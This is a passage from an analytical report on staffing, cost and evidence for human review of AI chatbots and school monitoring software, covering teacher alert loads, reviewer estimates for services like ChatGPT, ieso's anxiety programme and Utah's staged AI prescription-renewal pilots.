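This removes the influence of anything that made one group's rate permanently higher or lower, but not the influence of other changes in the Beacon counties at the same time. For example, districts that kept paying for Beacon may also have used pandemic funding to hire counsellors. County figures also include young people whose schools did not use the software, so its effect on the students it monitored would have to be larger than the county average suggests. A fall of a quarter across whole counties would be remarkable for an alerting tool, which is a reason to suspect that other changes contributed.

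The preprint acknowledges that it supports only limited conclusions about cause. GoGuardian (2025) repeats this caution in its announcement but says the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role in preventing suicide. In a later press release, GoGuardian (2025) cites the study as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives", but the study does not establish that Beacon saves lives.

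The Independent reports that no independent study has shown that such monitoring measurably reduces student suicide or violence. A 2023 report by RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND researchers wrote in Time that studies had not examined how many at-risk students the software missed, and that nobody had documented how schools and police responded to alerts or what happened to the students.

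A fairer test would introduce the software in a random half of a large district's schools and in the rest a year later. Suicide is too rare in one district to be a useful outcome, but researchers could compare how many students started counselling and how many went to hospital after harming themselves. They could also ask students whether they had become more careful about what they wrote.

### What carries over to chatbots

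Chatbots in schools raise some of the same difficulties. Students write about suicide in essays, joke about violence and use the school's software after staff have gone home. Whatever the software detects, the outcome still depends on whether an adult phones a parent, finds a counsellor or calls the police.

Lawrence's false-alarm rate does not apply to Khanmigo, SchoolAI and MagicSchool, which look for different things in different conversations. They may make fewer mistakes than a word list when a student is discussing a novel, because they can take the assignment into account. But their help pages describe alerts going straight to school staff, without the human screening that Gaggle says it does. Teachers would therefore receive false alarms that a moderator might have removed.

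A chatbot can also respond to the student. Alongside can ask what a student meant by a despairing sentence and offer a crisis line while the message to the school is on its way. Gaggle may find such a sentence in an essay draft, but it can't ask about it. Students may also disclose more to a chatbot than in a document because they expect a reply. But a classroom chatbot monitors only its own conversations, while an account scanner also covers emails and searches. GoGuardian now advertises that Beacon oversees students' use of AI, so schools may soon use both kinds of monitoring on the same chat.

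### One teacher's day

Suppose a teacher has 150 students in five classes of 30. Each day she teaches five 50-minute lessons, or 250 minutes, and has one 50-minute free period to plan and mark. Each student chats with the classroom chatbot once a day. Opening an alert, reading the conversation and deciding what to do takes five minutes. If a student has disclosed something serious, she needs another 30 minutes to find the student, bring in a counsellor and write down what happened.

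| Share of chats flagged | Alerts a day | Minutes reading | Free period left | Teaching time left | Teaching time left if one alert is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.75 | 4 | 46 | 250 | 250 |
| 2% | 3 | 15 | 35 | 250 | 250 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 250 | 232.5 |
| 10% | 15 | 75 | 0 | 225 | 195 |

All these inputs are invented, and the share of chats flagged matters most. At 2%, a day with one serious disclosure leaves her only five minutes to plan and mark. At 10%, she loses half a lesson every day even if no one discloses anything, and would probably stop reading the alerts properly.

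In practice, the load from serious alerts alone may be much lighter. Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At that rate, about 15 students in a group of 150 would set off alerts each year. If each set off only one, that would be one alert every 12 days in a 180-day school year. A chatbot that also reports spam, swearing and cheating could easily produce more. A school can reduce the load by sending teachers those reports once a week and interrupting them only for possible danger.

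Even a teacher who gets only one alert a month may not see it promptly. If a student writes about suicide at 9:05 a.m., a teacher who is in front of another class may not open the email alert until lunchtime. SchoolAI says it emails teachers because they are often away from their desks when students use its chatbot, but a teacher who can't look at her dashboard may not be able to check her email either.

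The makers' help pages explain what teachers can open, but don't show whether they open it. The companies could check their own records for how many alerts staff open, how long they take to do so, and how this changes after school hours. Schools could send an unannounced test alert and time the response.

### Why a teacher should not have to judge the risk

Judging whether a student is in danger means asking about suicidal intent, plans and past attempts, and knowing how to respond to the answers. Teachers are not trained for this as clinicians are. A teacher also has a class to look after, and she grades and disciplines the student she would be questioning. The student may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment in the next lesson.

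Many American states require teachers to report suspected abuse, suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, according to *AI Companion*, Kira Learning's help page for another classroom chatbot. A teacher can report a concern without deciding how serious the danger is, as long as she knows whom to call and someone can take over her class.

Many states also require schools to train staff in suicide prevention. Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues, in *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training*, found no association between these requirements and changes in youth suicide rates. Required training may be poor, and training might improve how teachers respond without measurably changing suicide rates. Still, the result gives schools little reason to expect a training course to make teachers a reliable crisis service.

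Schools can send the alerts to someone better placed to respond. SchoolAI lets a district choose recipients by category, so a counsellor could receive alerts about self-harm while teachers deal with profanity. MagicSchool recommends a shared email address so that the list doesn't need updating when staff change. Skill Struck's *Who gets notified when a student's chat interaction is flagged?* describes a system that emails the teacher, then any administrator assigned to the school, then the district's administrators. Alerting more people makes it more likely that someone reads the alert, but the school still has to name one person who must respond and a deputy for when that person is away.

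All of this assumes the school has a counsellor with time to see the student. The Independent quotes Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, as saying that without enough mental health counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

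## Staffing, cost and the limits of scale

A school with too few counsellors can't act on every alert, and a chatbot company with too few reviewers has the same problem. The company can estimate how many it needs with a simple formula:

reviewers needed = conversations a week × share flagged × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ productive hours per reviewer

Productive hours are the hours a reviewer spends on cases each week, excluding leave, breaks, training and meetings. If each reviewer has 30 productive hours a week and costs $100,000 a year in pay, benefits and supervision, each productive hour costs about $64. The 30 hours and the $100,000 are illustrative round numbers. A psychiatrist would cost far more, and an unlicensed reader could cost much less.

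A service that promises a response at any hour needs about six reviewers, however few users it has, because keeping one on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.6 people working 30 hours each. Six reviewers would cost about $600,000 a year and could handle about 1,000 cases a week at ten minutes per case. If the service flags only 50 conversations a week, the reviewers would be idle most of the time, and each flag would cost about $230. Small services could share a night team, much as one Missouri school district leaves its overnight alerts to GoGuardian's staff.

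### From a small trial to ChatGPT

| | Trial in which staff read everything | Service with 100,000 conversations a week | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26,000 exchanges in total | 2,240 or 5,760 a week | 1.8 million people a week |
| Time per case (assumed) | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reading time | 217 hours in total | 373 or 960 hours a week | 300,000 hours a week |
| Reviewers at 30 hours a week | About 2 for four weeks | About 12 or 32 | About 10,000 |
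| Cost at $64 an hour | About $14,000 in total | $1.2 million or $3.2 million a year | $1 billion a year |

In the Therabot trial, shown in the table, staff read every exchange. At 30 seconds per exchange, that comes to about two hours, or $130, per participant. Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that those who used Therabot spent an average of 6.2 hours on it, so staff would have spent about a third as long reading as users spent chatting. The cost per user would not fall in a larger service, because each new user adds another two hours of reading. The team also read in near real time. Keeping one reader on duty around the clock would have taken six people, though reading would have filled only a third of their time.

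The two flagging rates for the service with 100,000 conversations a week come from the LLM judge in the Ash audit. The judge flagged 5.76% of conversations in September 2025 under a loose rule and 2.24% in December under a stricter one. The stricter rule may not account for the whole drop, since the conversations came from different months.

The figures of 12 and 32 reviewers are minimums, because the formula assumes that reviewers are never idle and that cases can wait until someone is free. At the lower rate, the flags would keep 2.2 people busy around the clock, so the backlog would keep growing if only two were on duty. With three, the average wait would be about seven minutes, according to a standard queueing model that assumes flags arrive at random and some cases take much longer than others. But keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 17 reviewers, not 12. If users mostly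 write in the evening, the service would also have to schedule more reviewers then.

The ChatGPT estimate starts from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. NPR calculated 1.35 million in August 2026, based on 900 million. With 1.2 billion users, the number would be 1.8 million.

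The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the time per case. Cerebral's specialists usually sorted a flag within about a minute, and at that speed 1,000 reviewers would be enough for ChatGPT. If each of the 1.8 million people needed half an hour, including a phone call, OpenAI would need 30,000 reviewers.

The estimate also holds only if the software flags every user it should and no one else. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 13.7 million users a week, most of them wrongly, and reviewing them all would take about 76,000 reviewers. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reviewing them too would take up to 4,700 more reviewers, even with a perfect detector.

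Finding 10,000 licensed clinicians may be harder than paying for them. With a perfect detector, the cost would be $1 billion a year, or about 83 cents per user. Stamatis and colleagues cite a federal estimate that the United States needs about 6,800 more practitioners to fill the gaps in areas short of mental health professionals. OpenAI could recruit in other countries, and would have to for users who write in other languages, but it would often be taking clinicians from patients who are already waiting. Review would also increase demand on crisis lines. If reviewers passed even one in ten of the 1.8 million people to them, that would be 180,000 a week, more than 988 now handles from all sources.

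### How ieso used 97 minutes of a clinician's time

Clinicians can oversee more people if they see them at set points instead of reading their chats. ieso Digital Health, a British company that provides therapy for the National Health Service (NHS), tested an anxiety programme that works this way. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 299 adults who had access to the programme for up to nine weeks between October 2023 and May 2024.

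The programme's chatbot guided people through six modules based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), mainly using replies that clinicians had written in advance. A clinician assessed each participant at the start and offered an appointment at the end, and participants could request others in between. Research coordinators phoned participants every two weeks. A clinician reviewed a participant's case if their questionnaire scores or comments to a coordinator suggested a risk. Clinicians did not routinely read the chats.

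Palmer and colleagues compared participants with past NHS patients rather than a randomised control group. They matched these patients to participants on anxiety and depression scores, age and whether they had a chronic physical illness. Some of the patients had been waiting for treatment, some had received face-to-face CBT, and others had received CBT by typing to a therapist. Matching can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how much a person wanted to use an app.

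The main measure was the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

| Group | Average change, everyone who started | Average change, those who completed enough treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ieso programme | −5.4 | −7.4 |
| Waiting for treatment | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Face-to-face CBT | −6.0 | −6.4 |
| Typed CBT | −6.6 | −7.5 |

Before making the comparison, the researchers decided to count the programme as no worse than therapy if they could rule out a disadvantage of 1.8 points or more. Among everyone who started, the programme met that standard against face-to-face CBT but narrowly missed it against typed CBT, where the disadvantage could have been as large as 2.0 points. The figures for people who completed enough of the programme look better, but they cover only 169 of the 299 participants and leave out many who may have stopped because it wasn't helping.

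Clinicians in ieso's programme spent an average of 97 minutes in sessions with each participant. Palmer and colleagues estimate that ordinary treatment for generalised anxiety in the UK takes about eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes, roughly four times as long. A clinician with 30 productive hours a week could take on about 18 new people each week in the programme, compared with four or five in ordinary therapy.

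The first assessment took an average of 66 of the 97 minutes. Clinicians held only 47 review appointments during the programme, or about five minutes per participant averaged across the whole group. A chatbot company that skipped the assessment could claim an even greater saving, but it would lose the step that screened out unsuitable people. ieso excluded anyone at significant risk of harm or with more severe depression, and recorded no serious adverse events. Companies that let anyone sign up would probably spend much more time on crises.

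The 97 minutes leave out the coordinators' calls and any work that clinicians did outside sessions, such as answering messages. If each participant had four 15-minute calls, which is a guess, the calls would add an hour of staff time per participant. The total would still be well below the staff time for ordinary therapy.

The calls may also have been part of the treatment. *The impact of technology systems and level of support*, a meta-analysis of digital programmes for people with chronic illnesses, found that programmes with some professional support reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.28 for programmes without it. The programmes differed in other ways, so support may not explain the gap. But ieso tested its chatbot and staff together, as Dartmouth did with Therabot, so a company that cut the calls might not get the same results.

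### Cutting the load

The easiest way to reduce the load is to flag fewer conversations. The Ash audit allows a rough estimate of what this saves and misses. If the two months were otherwise alike, the looser rule found ten more risky conversations than the stricter one but required 208 more readings by psychologists. At ten minutes each, those readings would take about 35 hours in total and cost about $220 for each extra risky conversation found. That seems cheap if a reviewer can help the person, though the cost per conversation would rise if the company loosened the rule further.

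A company can also have software sort the flags before a human sees them. If the software only moves urgent cases to the top of the queue, reviewers still have to read every case, but the people in most danger wait less. Reviewers have fewer cases to read only if the software closes some itself, and then nobody sees the ones it closes by mistake. The software may also make the same mistakes as the detector, especially if both use the same language model.

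Unlicensed staff can read the flags first and pass the difficult ones to clinicians. ieso did something similar with its coordinators. A companion study, *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety*, describes them as nonclinical. Suppose unlicensed readers spent three minutes on each of the 5,760 flags in the larger case above and passed one in five to clinicians, who took ten minutes each. The service would need about 10 readers and 6 or 7 clinicians instead of 32 clinicians.

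The risk is that a reader closes a case that a clinician would have recognised. At Cerebral, trained labellers dismissed 40% of the messages they read from people who had a crisis within a week. Clinicians could limit this risk by rereading a random sample of closed cases and telling readers which messages they must always pass on, such as any that mention a past suicide attempt.

Random audits of unflagged conversations cost little and can reveal what the detector misses. If the service with 100,000 conversations a week audited 1% of the unflagged ones at three minutes each, it would need one or two more reviewers. But an audit mainly helps future users, because 99% of the people the detector missed would still go unnoticed. If auditors read one in ten conversations, a fault in the chatbot would affect ten people on average before the auditors saw a case, compared with 100 people if they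 read one in 100.

### Utah's test of shrinking review

A service can also start by reviewing everything and review less as the software builds a track record. Utah is testing this with psychiatric prescriptions. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, for 12 months so that the clinic's AI can renew some prescriptions.

The AI may only renew an existing prescription at the same dose. It can't renew controlled drugs or antipsychotics, and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for one. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out how review shrinks:

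| Stage | What doctors review | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Each request before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Each request afterwards | More than 99% |
| After that | A random sample every month | None stated |

The last stage also includes audits after incidents, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The pilot has no results yet. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year.

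Utah does have results from a similar pilot with Doctronic, whose AI has handled renewals of common medicines since January 2026. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, doctors were still authorising every request after about three months, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

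TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720 and passed 280 to a doctor. Doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing about 65 of the 720, and thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280. If they had read only the requests the AI passed to them, they would have had 72% fewer requests to review, but those 65 or so prescriptions would have been renewed without the extra check.

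The doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. That rate would fall well short of the 98% Utah requires of Legion, if the state counts agreement the same way. Many of the disagreements may have been minor. In an earlier analysis that Doctronic gave the state, none was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

Even 98% agreement would be weak evidence about rare errors. To pass the first stage, Legion's AI can disagree with the doctors at most four times in 250 requests. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250. Doctronic's doctors also judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If Legion's doctors do the same, a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from the AI could mislead the doctor too, and the state would count the case as agreement.

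Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, including checks for side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the AI had to prove consistently safe before review could be reduced. This addresses the board's concern better for the current stage than for the last one, in which the AI would renew most prescriptions on its own. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state has also added three pilots that could lead to AI providing care plans and medication without human review.

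A chatbot company could copy the stages, but it would need far more cases, because a conversation can go wrong in many ways, whereas a renewal is a single decision with a few possible answers. Reading the first 5,000 conversations with a new chatbot, at ten minutes each, would take one reviewer about 28 weeks. If none were harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 0.06%, by the calculation used earlier for Woebot. In a service with 100,000 conversations a week, that would be 60 a week.

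The record also becomes less relevant whenever the company changes the model. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny. A company that reduces review in stages should therefore return to reading everything after each major update, at least for a while.

### Who pays for the reviewers

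Employers pay for reviewers at companies such as Lyra Health and Spring Health as part of the mental health care they buy for their staff. The cost per worker is small if enough people share it. A team of 17 reviewers serving employers with 500,000 workers would cost $3.40 per worker a year. But people may lose access when they lose their job, which is when some of them need it most. Some may also avoid a service their employer pays for, even if the employer never sees their chats.

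A school or district that buys a chatbot pays for the software and any reviewers the company employs, but its own staff must follow up the alerts. Utah has made an agreement with ElizaChat, an app that schools can offer to teenagers for their mental health, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. A district comparing such apps should include its counsellors' hours in the cost, because an app with a lower price could cost more overall if it sends more false alarms.

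Insurers usually pay clinicians for appointments, so it is hard to bill for reading a patient's chats between them. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors who handle renewal requests by email are doing unpaid work. A therapist who reads a client's chats with a companion app could also go unpaid. Insurers could instead pay a monthly fee for overseeing each patient, but they would need a way to check that the clinician was reading the chats. In Britain, the NHS pays for ieso's typed therapy and could save money if a programme that uses a quarter of the clinician time works as well.

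Patients can also pay directly, but low prices cover little review time. Doctronic charges $4 per prescription renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and plans to have people check only about 10% of renewals after the first 250 in each drug class. At $64 an hour, which is low for a doctor, $4 buys less than four minutes of review. A ten-minute check of every renewal would cost more than $10, while checking one in ten would cost about $1 per renewal. Doctronic may therefore lose money on each renewal until the later stages, when the state would allow less review, and this gives it a strong reason to want those stages to begin.

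A company that runs a free consumer service has to pay its reviewers out of subscriptions, advertising or investors' money. Reviewers bring in no revenue, and most state laws on companion chatbots don't require them. Subscribers could subsidise review for everyone else, but a company might be tempted to offer it only to subscribers, which would exclude people who can afford neither a subscription nor a therapist. Referring users to 988 costs the company almost nothing, because taxpayers fund most of the counselling that follows.
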